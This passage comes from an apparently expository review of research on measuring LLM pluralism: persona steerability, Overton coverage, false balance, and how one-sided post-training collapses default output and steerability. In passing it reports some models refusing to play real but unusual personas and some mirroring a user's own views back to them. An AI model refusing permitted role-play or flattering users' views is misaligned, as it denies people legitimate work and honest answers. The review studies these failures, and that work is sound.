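For simplicity, suppose each distribution is a single percentage. A model gives agreeable answers 80% of the time by default and 90% after one agreeable statement, so the positive index is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. After one disagreeable statement, it gives agreeable answers 20% of the time, so the negative index is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Because the model had only 20 points of room to become more agreeable, it looks far less steerable in that direction than in the other.

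That pattern resembles the published results. Miehling and colleagues tested six models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. With one statement about personality or preferences, Llama 3 8B moved by 0.20 in the positive direction and 0.66 in the negative direction. IBM's Granite 7B, the least steerable of the six, moved by 0.07 and 0.19. Some baselines were already almost at one end of the scale, which must account for part of the asymmetry. That can't explain why Granite moved so little in both directions, because a model near one end of the scale still has plenty of room to move toward the other.

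As the number of statements (k) grew, the more advanced models moved further and levelled off sooner. Miehling and colleagues suggest that these models can infer the request from fewer statements. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, however, was sometimes steered less as k grew. One explanation the researchers offer is that some models' defences against prompts that pile up examples of forbidden behaviour also resist ordinary steering.

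### People with unusual combinations of views

Most of these tests specify one characteristic at a time, but real people combine several, sometimes in unexpected ways. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) calls a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely, as with a political liberal who wants higher military spending. In Pew data, 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

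Liu and colleagues gave seven models a demographic group and a stance, and had them write statements that such a person would agree with. GPT-4 then judged which side of the issue each statement supported, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 1,200. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that support the stance in the prompt. These are the averages:

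| Topic of the stance | Congruous personas | Incongruous personas |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 82.8 | 78.1 |

The average gap is 9.7 percentage points. Every prompt stated the stance, so the models did not have to guess it. When they failed to express it, they sometimes wrote what a stereotypical member of the group would say. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most steerable of the seven models, was nearly perfect on congruous political personas but fell to 83.5% on incongruous ones.

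GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always took the right side, but its arguments for that side were the least varied of any model's. Liu and colleagues measured variety as the average distance in meaning between pairs of statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19, compared with 0.54 for the most varied model.

They also compared steerability with default output. For each issue, they recorded which stance a model preferred when it answered the original survey question without a persona, and which stance it was easier to steer towards. The two stances matched 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance, and default preferences explained about 2% of the variation in steerability. This is direct evidence that a neutral test is a poor guide to what a model will do on request. However, one task was multiple choice and the other free text, so some of the mismatch may come from the difference in format.

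Newer methods and models still have trouble with unusual personas. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes a model that often collapses to a single consistent position when a persona holds conflicting views. The paper suggests that this happens because training penalises contradiction and the training data is full of people with consistent views. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a model sometimes refuses to play a persona, such as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant, because it treats an unusual but real combination of traits as contradictory.

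*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that steerability towards political personas increases with model size, most clearly in Google's Gemma family. But it remains uneven. A model asked to answer as someone on the authoritarian left still took the libertarian side on some social questions. The paper suggests that some combinations of views may be scarce in the training data, or that post-training may have altered them. Longer persona descriptions helped the larger models reach the economic extremes but did not help models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

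Together, these isolated cases confirm that the failure persists, but they don't show whether it is as common as it was in 2024. Finding out whether the 9.7-point gap has shrunk would require repeating the comparison of congruous and incongruous personas on current models.

### How a score can reward caricature

The earlier model, which always says "definitely not" when asked to answer as a shopkeeper, would score 100% on a test that awards a point for giving the shopkeepers' most common answer. A model that gave each answer as often as real shopkeepers do would score only 60%, because 40% of them give a different answer. To raise that model's score, a developer would have to make it less accurate.

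The Wasserstein score reverses the ranking. The exact copy scores 1.00 and the caricature 0.82. A third model gives the four answers 5%, 10%, 45% and 40% of the time. It scores 0.91, even though its most common answer, "probably not", differs from the shopkeepers'.

Santurkar and colleagues used this difference to detect the caricature in text-davinci-003. They sharpened each political group's answers until the most common one dominated, then checked whether the model's answers were closer to the real or the sharpened version. Looking only at the most common answers would have suggested that the model represented Democrats very well.

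Comparing distributions penalises caricature only to the extent that members of the group disagree with each other. If 99% of shopkeepers said "definitely not", the caricature would score almost 1. A test for stereotyping therefore needs questions that divide the group, as well as questions that separate it from other groups.

Miehling and colleagues' index has no protection against caricature, which they acknowledge they haven't studied. A model reaches the extreme by giving every answer in the direction of the trait, whether or not any real person would. The index measures how far a request can push a model, but a tester needs human data to judge whether the model has gone too far.

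Persona prompts push models too far in practice. In the book ratings that Meister and colleagues collected, 33% of the Democrats' answers were "very unlikely to read" and 12% were "very likely". When five models were prompted to answer as Democrats, the figures were 13% and 25%. Their answers apparently reflected a stereotype that Democrats are great readers. Adding real answer distributions to the prompt greatly reduced the error.

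Stereotypes can also differ between models. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), partisan personas received briefing material and then answered questions about political parties. GPT-5.1's personas shifted in the wrong direction on questions about the opposing party and too far on questions about their own. Gemini's personas were close to the human result on the opposing party but shifted in the wrong direction on their own. The paper attributes the GPT-5.1 result to a stereotype that partisans are hostile to opponents, and the Gemini result to a stereotype that they are loyal to their own side. Averaging over all the questions could hide both errors, because they are in opposite directions.

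Free-text answers can take the right stance every time and still caricature a group, as the narrow statements from GPT-3.5 Turbo suggest. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* found signs of this in self-descriptions that models wrote for simulated people. The descriptions were less varied for marginalised gender and ethnic groups, and they repeated more of the words that set a group apart. A score that records only the stance would miss this, so a test of written answers has to measure variety separately and, ideally, compare it with the variety in real members' writing.

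### The tests side by side

A low score has a different meaning in each of these tests, and often more than one possible cause:

| Test | Prompt condition | Quantity measured | What a low score could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness, Santurkar and colleagues | Question alone | Match between the default and a population's answers | The default has collapsed, or it resembles another population. Steerability could still be high. |
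| Steerability, Santurkar and colleagues | Group description, best of three wordings | Match between the steered answers and the group's | The request has little effect, or it produces a caricature. |
| Letter probabilities, Meister and colleagues | Persona, with or without real data on similar questions | Distance between the probabilities for one answer and the group's answers | The probabilities pile up on one or two answers, even if the model knows the group's views. |
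| Sequence of 30 answers, Meister and colleagues | As above | Distance between the simulated sample and the group's answers | The model lacks the knowledge or samples badly. Some of the error comes from the small sample. |
| Stated percentages, Meister and colleagues | As above | Distance between the model's estimate and the group's answers | The model doesn't know the group's views, or holds a stereotype of them. |
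| SimBench, Hu and colleagues | Description of the study's participants or a subgroup | Improvement over the uniform answer | The model lacks knowledge of the group, is overconfident, or avoids disreputable views. |
| Steerability index, Miehling and colleagues | One or more statements to adopt as principles | Movement from the baseline | The model resists the request, or its baseline is already near the extreme. |
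| Persona-steered statements, Liu and colleagues | Demographic group plus a stance | Share of statements that support the stance | A stereotype of the group overrides the stance in the prompt. |

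## Overton tests: several views inside one answer

Most of these tests assign each answer to a single view, but assistants often respond to a contested question with a paragraph that sets out several. To describe such answers, Sorensen and colleagues first define correct and reasonable answers. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The Overton window of a question x, written W(x), is the set of its reasonable answers, minus any that a developer rules out for reasons such as safety. The term comes from political science, where it means the range of policy ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

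A response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains or synthesises every answer in the window. The natural score is coverage:

coverage = (number of views in W(x) that the response contains) / (number of views in W(x))

A response could reach full coverage by listing every view anyone has ever held, including absurd ones. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore pairs coverage with validity, a check that people support the views in the response or regard them as defensible.

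### The same balanced paragraph every time

Suppose the town's question has four reasonable answers: close the centre for cleaner air, close it for safer streets, keep it open for the shops, or keep it open for the ambulances. One model always returns the same paragraph, which sets out all four. Its coverage is 1, but 100 of its responses contain no more variety than one. Another model gives one view per response, and gives each view in proportion to how many residents hold it. Its default output matches the residents' views perfectly, but its coverage is only 0.25.

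Testers measure both coverage and the default output with a neutral prompt. Coverage counts the views within one response, whereas the default output distribution records how often each view appears across many responses. A model that gives several views in each response could therefore fail a population-match test, while one that gives a single view per response would fail a coverage test.

Neither result shows how steerable the models are. If someone asked the first model for the case against closing the centre, it might write a good leaflet or it might return its usual paragraph.

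### Llama 2 before and after alignment

Earlier studies had found that post-training makes a model's responses less varied. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether the variety had disappeared or had moved inside the individual responses. They compared three versions of Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters:

- the base model;
- Llama 2 Chat, which Meta made from it by post-training;
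- the base model with a prompt called URIAL, which contains instructions and three examples of an assistant answering questions.

They used two sets of questions. ConflictingQA has 434 short yes/no questions on controversial topics, and LIMA-OE has 50 open-ended ones, such as who the greatest woman in history was. For each question, they drew five responses and measured the vocabulary overlap between every pair. On ConflictingQA, the average overlap was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, so the chat model's responses were less varied. But they were also about eleven times as long.

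Lake and colleagues then looked for information that the chat model had lost. GPT-4 rated how fully a chat response covered the content of each base response, and how helpful the base response was. Base responses that contained something the chat response lacked tended to be unhelpful. One, for example, was a block of computer data.

For ConflictingQA, GPT-4 also labelled the stance of each response as "yes", "no", "both" (it presented both perspectives) or "other" (it was off-topic or didn't answer). The base model mostly gave one side. The chat model shifted markedly towards "both", and its five responses to a question agreed with each other more often. Lake and colleagues measured this agreement by entropy, which is zero when all five labels are the same and 0.97 bits when three are "yes" and two are "no". They argue that alignment reduced distributional pluralism and increased Overton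 pluralism. They attribute the apparent loss of diversity largely to quality control and to combining information into longer answers.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was also in the first comparison, fits this explanation less well. On ConflictingQA, its responses overlapped even more than those of Llama 2 Chat (0.45) but were less than a quarter as long. The stance analysis covered only the Llama 2 models, so we don't know how many of these short responses gave both sides.

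Lake and colleagues also tested whether prompting alone could make a base model imitate its aligned counterpart, using Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Their prompts ranged from a few fixed examples to examples plus a summary of the answer the base model was supposed to imitate. With the most informative prompts, the closest of five Llama 2 base responses had an overlap of 0.33 with the chat response on LIMA-OE and 0.31 on ConflictingQA. The average overlap between two chat responses was 0.34 on LIMA-OE and 0.36 on ConflictingQA. The researchers conclude that alignment mostly brings out behaviour the base model already has.

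The comparison favors the base model, because it matches the best of five attempts against an average and because a summary reveals much of the answer. It also runs in only one direction. To detect steerability loss, a researcher would need to prompt the chat model for the one-sided answers that the base model gave.

The results are only partly reassuring about minority views. Lake and colleagues found no evidence on these questions that alignment systematically suppressed particular viewpoints, but they warn that their analysis cannot detect views that the base model never had. A response counts as "both" if it gives one argument on each side, whether or not it mentions ambulances. If the base model raises the ambulance objection in 1% of its responses, there is only about a 5% chance that it appears in a sample of five, so its later loss would usually go unnoticed. If GPT-4 rates an unpopular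 view as unhelpful, losing that view looks like an improvement in quality. The Llama and Mistral models date from 2023 and are very small by current standards, and Lake and colleagues say that larger models might behave differently.

### Windows built from people's votes

Yes/no questions also limit the window to two views, which Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) call unrealistic in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They instead build each window from people's judgments. They recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 of them political and 45 on subjects such as religion, family and work.

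For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view, rated how well the responses of eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. The groups seem to reflect real differences, since participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from outside it.

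A response covers a viewpoint if the group that holds it gives the response an average rating of at least 4 out of 5, meaning "mostly represented". The OvertonScore is the average share of viewpoints covered. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to how many people hold it. On gun control, for example, participants fell into six groups. The response from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, a group of about 61% who wanted stricter laws and a group of about 5% with a mixed position. It scored 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. The other seven models covered none of the six.

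These are the scores after adjustment for the difficulty of the questions:

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | Political | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
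| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

All the scores are low, which matters more than the ranking. In the first column, only Gemma differs from the average by more than chance would explain. DeepSeek V3 comes first overall and last on the political questions. Responses that satisfied only the largest group on each question would get a weighted score of 0.524, higher than the score of every model except DeepSeek V3. Even if we count a viewpoint as covered when any of the eight models covers it, the unweighted score rises only to 0.69.

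The windows are rough because only about 60 people answered each question, so a "viewpoint" can be one person's idiosyncrasy. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one viewpoint out of four and scored 0.25 unweighted but 0.017 weighted, or about one participant in 60. A window can also omit a view that millions share, since a view held by 1% of the population has a 55% chance of being absent from a group of 60.

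Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with political slant, which other researchers had measured from users' judgments. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (r = −0.41). *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites this as proof that covering many views differs from giving safe, centrist answers. The distinction is sound, but a correlation across seven models and 15 questions is weak evidence for it.

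### Replacing the human raters

Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them. For each prediction, they gave the model the participant's written view and ratings of the seven other responses to the same question. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging those seven ratings gave an error of 0.70, so the model was only slightly more accurate.

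They nevertheless report a rank correlation of 0.88 between automatic and human scores for the models. They replaced one model's human ratings at a time with predicted scores, kept the human ratings for the other seven, and averaged the results. If all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. This is mostly because of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and the participants ranked seventh. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The automatic judge may help place one new model among others that people have already rated, but it is much less reliable for ranking a whole set of unrated models. The test also covered only the 15 political questions.

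The automatic results for newer models are therefore tentative. On the political questions, Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of the eleven models. All three models date from 2025.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) also criticizes studies of Overton pluralism for not discussing which topics the models leave out. It proposes measuring how prominent each topic is in the responses, so a researcher could notice, for instance, if the ambulance objection had shrunk from a paragraph to a clause.

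*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks crowd-written answers into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's response covers. Coverage fell systematically when the prompt revealed what the user believed. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) similarly argues that a model trained to present many views across the population may still reflect each user's own view back to them. A resident who mentions that she owns a shop might therefore get a one-sided answer without asking for one.

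### Training for coverage

If models cover too few views, developers can reward them for covering more. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained four small models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters this way. Their data contain about 31,000 social situations, each with at least five perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed.

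They first fine-tuned each model to write a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. Then they used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward has three parts:

- up to 1.5 points for coverage, the share of reference perspectives that match a perspective in the response;
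- up to 0.3 points for uniqueness, the share of listed perspectives that don't repeat one another;
- up to 0.2 points for following the format.

A small text-similarity model matches each perspective in the response to at most one reference, so a vague sentence cannot count as several views at once. The uniqueness reward was also necessary, because responses kept getting longer during training without it but stabilized in length when it was included. Fu and colleagues interpret the growth as the model inflating its answers to gain coverage.

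On test situations from the same collection, a separate model estimated how strongly each response implied the reference perspectives. Qwen3-8B scored 21.0 when the prompt asked only for an analysis, 27.3 when it asked for several perspectives, and 47.2 after the training. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 39.2 when asked for several perspectives.

Some of that advantage probably comes from familiarity with the test. The trained model had learned from the same kind of references that the test uses, which derive from lists of values, rights and duties. The prompt for the untrained models suggested historical, technical and economic perspectives instead. On OvertonBench questions, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.428, compared with 0.337 for its untrained version and 0.441 for GPT-5.4.

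These figures aren't comparable with the human scores in the table, because Fu and colleagues changed the automatic judge's criterion. The judge was originally instructed to assess whether a participant would feel that the whole response represents their view. Under the new instructions, it assesses whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches. Fu and colleagues made the change because the original criterion tends to favour a response that takes a single side. Their benchmarks measure coverage and general quality, so the gains don't show whether the trained models would still argue one side on request.

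### False balance

A model that gives space to every view may make them all look equally credible, which is false balance when the evidence or public opinion is lopsided. For example, ConflictingQA includes the question of whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and a response that presented both perspectives would count as pluralistic there.

Sorensen and colleagues anticipate the objection. They attribute false balance to a badly defined window, since the window should exclude unreasonable answers. As a remedy, they suggest that a response could also state the support or certainty for each answer, though they note that the models of 2024 struggled with this.

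The first part of the reply is weaker than it looks because, under their definition, popularity alone can make an answer reasonable. A false belief enters the window if enough people hold it, unless the evidence against it is conclusive or a developer removes it.

Stating how much support each view has is more promising. A response could report that most residents favour closing the centre, that about a third oppose it, and that few of the opponents mention ambulances. But the number of people who worry about ambulance delays doesn't show whether the closure would cause them, so the response should also describe the evidence. The figures must also be accurate. In a study by Meister and colleagues, the percentages GPT-4 stated were far enough off, on average, to turn a 70/30 split into one close to 50/50.

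The choice of score can make the problem worse. On gay conversion therapy, the participants in OvertonBench fell into 13 groups. Three models covered only two of these groups, which together contained 82% of the participants, so they scored 0.15 unweighted and 0.82 weighted. A developer who tried to raise the unweighted score would have to include the views of the other eleven groups, which together contained only 18% of the participants.

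### Mentioning a view and arguing for it

A balanced paragraph might give view B one clause, such as "some shopkeepers fear losing customers". A resident who wants a leaflet against the closure needs the argument developed, with the other views left out or answered. OvertonBench requires more than a mention, because the people who hold a view must feel mostly represented by the response, but it doesn't require the model to argue for that view alone.

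There is only indirect evidence on whether the one ability implies the other. In the persona tests by Liu and colleagues, models sometimes failed to support a stance stated outright in the prompt. A model that can repeat a view evidently won't always argue for it, although the persona may have caused some of those failures.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) come closer to answering this question with the Political Overton Window, their term for the range of political views that a model will espouse or refuse to espouse. *Coordinates of Capability* reports that they found the width of this range to be a separate property from the model's central political position. A researcher could test whether coverage predicts which views a model will argue for by asking it to defend, one at a time, the views it mentions in its balanced answers.

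## What one round of post-training does to each

To find out whether training took something away from a model, researchers have to run the same tests before and after training. Dierking and colleagues did this for default output and steerability, using training data that favoured one side. Recursive training repeats such rounds many times, usually on text whose slant nobody chose, so a single round with a known slant is the best-controlled evidence of what each round might do.

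### How a small preference becomes a large one

For any single prompt, the ideal solution to the RLHF problem is:

p*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here p₀ is the starting model, r is the reward, and a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from p₀. If "yes" gets Δ more reward than "no", the odds of "yes" are multiplied by exp(βΔ). Suppose the model answers yes to the town's question 70% of the time and Δ is only 0.1. The ideal model then answers yes 86% of the time with β = 10 and 99.7% of the time with β = 50.

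This accounts for default collapse, but the formula treats each prompt separately. If the training prompts include no requests for view B, the effect on such requests depends on how the change spreads through the weights that all prompts share. Suppose the odds of "yes" rise by the same factor under the opponent prompt, where the model initially answers no 95% of the time. It would then answer no 87% of the time with β = 10 and 11% of the time with β = 50. In this simplified case, the default collapses first, and steerability collapses too if β is large enough. Whether a real network does the same has to be tested by experiment.

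### Six values and twelve runs

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students reviewed them. They cover six dimensions from the work of Geert Hofstede, who studied how values differ between countries:

| Dimension | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Question authority | Defer to leaders |
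| Individualism | Put the group first | Put individual choice first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Leave plans open | Plan in advance |
| Achievement | Value care and quality of life | Value competition and status |
| Long-term orientation | Favour nearer-term outcomes | Persist and save for the future |
| Indulgence | Limit pleasures by social norms | Enjoy life freely |

For each dimension, the team trained one copy of a model towards one side and another copy towards the other, which makes twelve runs per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on the other 1,536. The test questions include every question about work and family, so the team could check whether the effects extended to topics absent from training.

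Each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) received three kinds of prompt. The default prompt asks the model to answer from the perspective it would normally take. The steering prompt describes one side as a principle and tells the model that any answer inconsistent with it is wrong. The recognition prompt gives the same description and asks only which action fits it better. The steering prompt is about as forceful as an instruction can be, so weak wording is unlikely to explain a failure to follow it.

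Each score is a percentage of questions. The default score is the percentage on which the trained side's answer is the more likely of the two, so a model that gave that answer 51% of the time on every question would score 100%. A question counts toward recognition or steerability only if the model gets the right answer for both sides.

### The default moves first

Llama-3.1 favoured the trained side by default on 50% of the test questions before training and on 100% after three epochs (passes through the training questions). The starting figure is 50% by construction, because every training run towards one side is paired with a run towards the other. Steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%, and recognition fell from 76% to 11%. When steering failed, the models gave the trained side's answer whichever side the prompt requested.

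The default output changed first, with all three models favouring the trained side on nearly every test question within a small fraction of the first epoch. Steerability took slightly longer to fall. After 48 training steps, roughly a tenth of an epoch, Llama-3.1 was steerable on only 27% of the questions.

The difference between default output and steerability was clearer with DPO. The default collapsed almost completely at every value of β, but final steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and fell below 25% at β = 20. One round of one-sided training can therefore collapse the default without destroying steerability. The GPT-4.1 mini trained at β = 0.5 resembles the hypothetical model 2, whose default had collapsed but which still argued against closing the town centre when asked.

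The effects also reached topics outside the training data. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 favoured the trained side on 99% of both the work and the family questions, and was steerable on about 1% of each. Dierking and colleagues conclude that the model comes to favour the underlying value and does not merely memorise answers. The pattern held in all twelve runs, including those that trained against the side the model had originally preferred. The original model had a clear preference in five of the six dimensions, and in those five, steerability fell faster when training went against that preference.

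### Recognition lost and restored

On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. Dierking and colleagues infer that the models usually failed because they could not tell which answer the opposing view called for, and that only a small share of failures occurred because the models refused to give an answer they knew.

They then tried to repair recognition by training the collapsed Llama-3.1 models on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both sides and no steering prompts. The table gives averages over the twelve runs. A language model scored each free-text answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full support for the trained or requested side.

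| Measure | Original model | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default favours the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-text default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-text steering, both sides averaged | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

One round of post-training restored steerability but mostly left the default where the one-sided training had put it. In ten of the twelve runs, the default still favoured the trained side on at least 92% of questions, but in one of the runs on long-term orientation the figure fell to 35%. The improvement also carried over to work and family, where steerability reached 94% and 93%.

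Recovery took only a few training steps, and the recovered skill extended to unfamiliar topics. This suggests that the one-sided training had blocked access to the opposing view rather than erased it. The recovery is weaker evidence that lost recognition causes lost steerability. In both tasks, the model is given a principle and must choose between two actions, so learning to pay attention to the principle in one task is good practice for the other. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not claim to have shown causation.

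The recognition scores raise another doubt. A model that guessed at random on each description would get both right on about 25% of the questions. Llama-3.1 scored 11% after training, so it was not guessing. It was probably giving the trained side's answer to both descriptions, as it did under steering. If so, the recognition test may have measured a habit of choosing one kind of answer from any pair rather than ignorance of what the opposing view implies.

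The original model's results also show that recognition, as measured here, isn't strictly necessary for steering. The model was steerable on 88% of the questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%, so on at least 12% it followed both requests without passing the test.

### Answers in the model's own words

The models trained only on multiple choice, but Dierking and colleagues also had them answer in a few sentences. The default shifted in these answers too, from 4.00 to 5.54 after 48 steps and to 6.09 by the end.

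Steerability fell much less in free-text answers than in multiple choice. Requests for the trained side worked as well as before training. Answers to requests for the opposing side scored 6.28 before training, 4.89 after 1,314 steps and 5.12 at the end. The final models still leaned towards the opposing view when asked for it, although they almost never picked it from a pair of options. GPT-4.1 mini kept most of its free-text steerability until the last two checkpoints, judging by 75 answers per checkpoint.

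A model that had lost the information about what the opposing view implies could hardly argue for it in prose. The free-text scores therefore suggest that much of the collapse in multiple choice is specific to that format, which was also the training format. Support for the opposing side in prose still fell by about half, from 2.28 points to 1.12, measured from the neutral point.

An average of 5.12 can result from different kinds of behaviour. Every answer might support the opposing view mildly, or most might support it strongly while some support the trained side. Someone who wanted a leaflet against closing the town centre would get a weak one in the first case. In the second, they would usually get a good one, but occasionally one in favour of the closure.

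### Weak pressure and long training

The RLHF experiments only partly support the idea that stronger pressure towards one side destroys steerability. Dierking and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama-3.1 with values of β from 5 to 1,000. In multiple choice, the results fit the idea. Default answers were on the trained side 52% of the time at β = 5 and 92% at β = 1,000, and steerability fell faster at larger β.

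In free text, the default again followed the pressure, rising from 4.42 at β = 5 to 6.16 at β = 1,000, but steerability did not. After 48 steps, every copy's steerability was still close to the original score of 6.28. By the end, all had fallen to between 4.30 and 5.50, and the copies under the weakest pressure were among the least steerable, scoring 4.31 at β = 10 compared with 5.38 at β = 1,000. These scores average requests for both sides, so a model that ignored the instruction completely would score exactly 4, which is close to the score at β = 10.

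The free-text loss increased with the length of training rather than the strength of the reward. A long run may weaken a model's attention to instructions even when the reward hardly changes its default output. Dierking and colleagues cite related work by Goyal and colleagues, in which models relied first more and then less on prompt information that contradicted memorised facts as instruction tuning went on.

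On average, the copy at β = 10 favoured the trained side on only 57% of questions. That doesn't make it an example of the hypothetical model 3, which keeps a representative default but ignores requests, because the average combines runs trained in opposite directions. In four of the six dimensions, both copies ended up on the side the original model had already preferred, whichever side the reward favoured. Two models that have collapsed onto the same side average 50% on this score, so an average near 50% doesn't prove that the default stayed balanced.

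The weakly trained models had also deteriorated in other ways. At β = 10, they put only 13% of their probability on the letters A and B, and the judge accepted only 69% of their written answers as genuine attempts at the question. The acceptance rate was no better for the most strongly trained models, at 66% to 67%. The scores at different pressures are therefore based on somewhat different sets of usable answers.

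### A quarter of the labels disagree

To imitate the disagreement in real preference data, Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions before fitting the reward model. With 25% reversed, the reward model still scored the majority side's answer higher on 83% to 100% of questions, depending on the dimension. At β = 1,000, the default reached 93% on the trained side, compared with 92% when all the labels agreed. With 45% reversed, the default reached 70%.

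So a minority of a quarter made almost no difference to the default under strong pressure. This may be partly because each training question had only one label. The labels couldn't show that people disagreed about a given question, so the reward model learned the general pattern and not the exceptions scattered at random through it. If the town's planners collected one resident's preference on each of 200 questions about traffic, a reward model could likewise treat the dissenters' answers as noise.

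### Survey questions fit the recognition account badly

Dierking and colleagues repeated the supervised fine-tuning on Pew survey questions, using the majority positions of two groups as the opposing sides. The groups were very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans for politics, and atheists and Protestants for religion. The team kept only questions on which more than 65% of one group took one position and more than 65% of the other took the opposite position, which left 719 questions on politics and 97 on religion.

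| Measure | Original model | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Politics, steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Religion, recognition | 14% | 19% | 78% |
| Religion, steerability | 42% | 32% | 78% |

Recognition training helped again, while about 90% of default answers stayed on the trained side. But during the one-sided training, recognition rose while steerability fell. If losing recognition had made the models harder to steer, both should have fallen, as they did on CDEval.

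The starting scores are just as much of a problem. On politics, the original model followed both requests on 46% of the questions but passed the recognition test on only 13%, about half the rate expected from random guessing. So on at least a third of the questions, it answered correctly as each group but failed when asked which answer each group would give. The recognition test evidently failed to measure much of what the model knew about the groups. The religion figures deserve less weight because they rest on 50 test questions, so each question moves them by two points.

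Steerability also fell far less on the survey questions, by 15 percentage points on politics compared with 87 on CDEval. Dierking and colleagues attribute this mainly to the low starting point and to positions that are harder to learn and generalise. A rule such as "put the individual first" covers hundreds of CDEval questions, while party positions on guns, taxes and immigration are harder to derive from one rule.

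### How far to trust the scores

Each configuration was run only once, so it is unknown how much the results would change with a different random order of the questions. The main CDEval result is unlikely to be an accident, because three models and twelve runs agree. Small differences between neighbouring values of β are less reliable, such as the default favouring the trained side 96% of the time at β = 200 but 86% at β = 500.

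The other weakness is the scoring method. The models trained by choosing between full sentences, but the test compared the probabilities of the letters A and B. After fine-tuning, three of the twelve Llama-3.1 models put almost no probability on either letter, so for those three the comparison is a poor measure of which answer the model prefers.

For supervised fine-tuning, this doesn't change the conclusion. In the six models that still put at least 80% of their probability on the letters, steerability was at most 0.9%. Steerability also recovered after recognition training in the five models that kept at least half of their probability on the letters, averaging 95%. The RLHF results are less certain, because in most of those runs the letters received less than 40% of the probability.

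These experiments isolate a one-sided signal by design, and Dierking and colleagues say the experiments don't describe deployed assistants, whose training combines many goals. Comparing released models before and after their ordinary post-training is less controlled but closer to practice.

### Learning a person's views from examples

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, mainly on steerability by example. Its test collection, Spectrum Suite, has more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In one task, the prompt contains some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, and the model has to predict that person's next answer.

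On tasks with a fixed set of answers, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of the 7 involved predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction tuning trains for. On eight ordinary tests of ability, also with examples in the prompt, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. The tuned models could still use examples to work out what a task was, but they had more trouble using them to work out what a particular person thinks.

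Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the true answer, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. For Gemma and Qwen, it was worse after instruction tuning in all 50 comparisons. For Llama, it was worse in 11, unchanged in 11 and better in 3.

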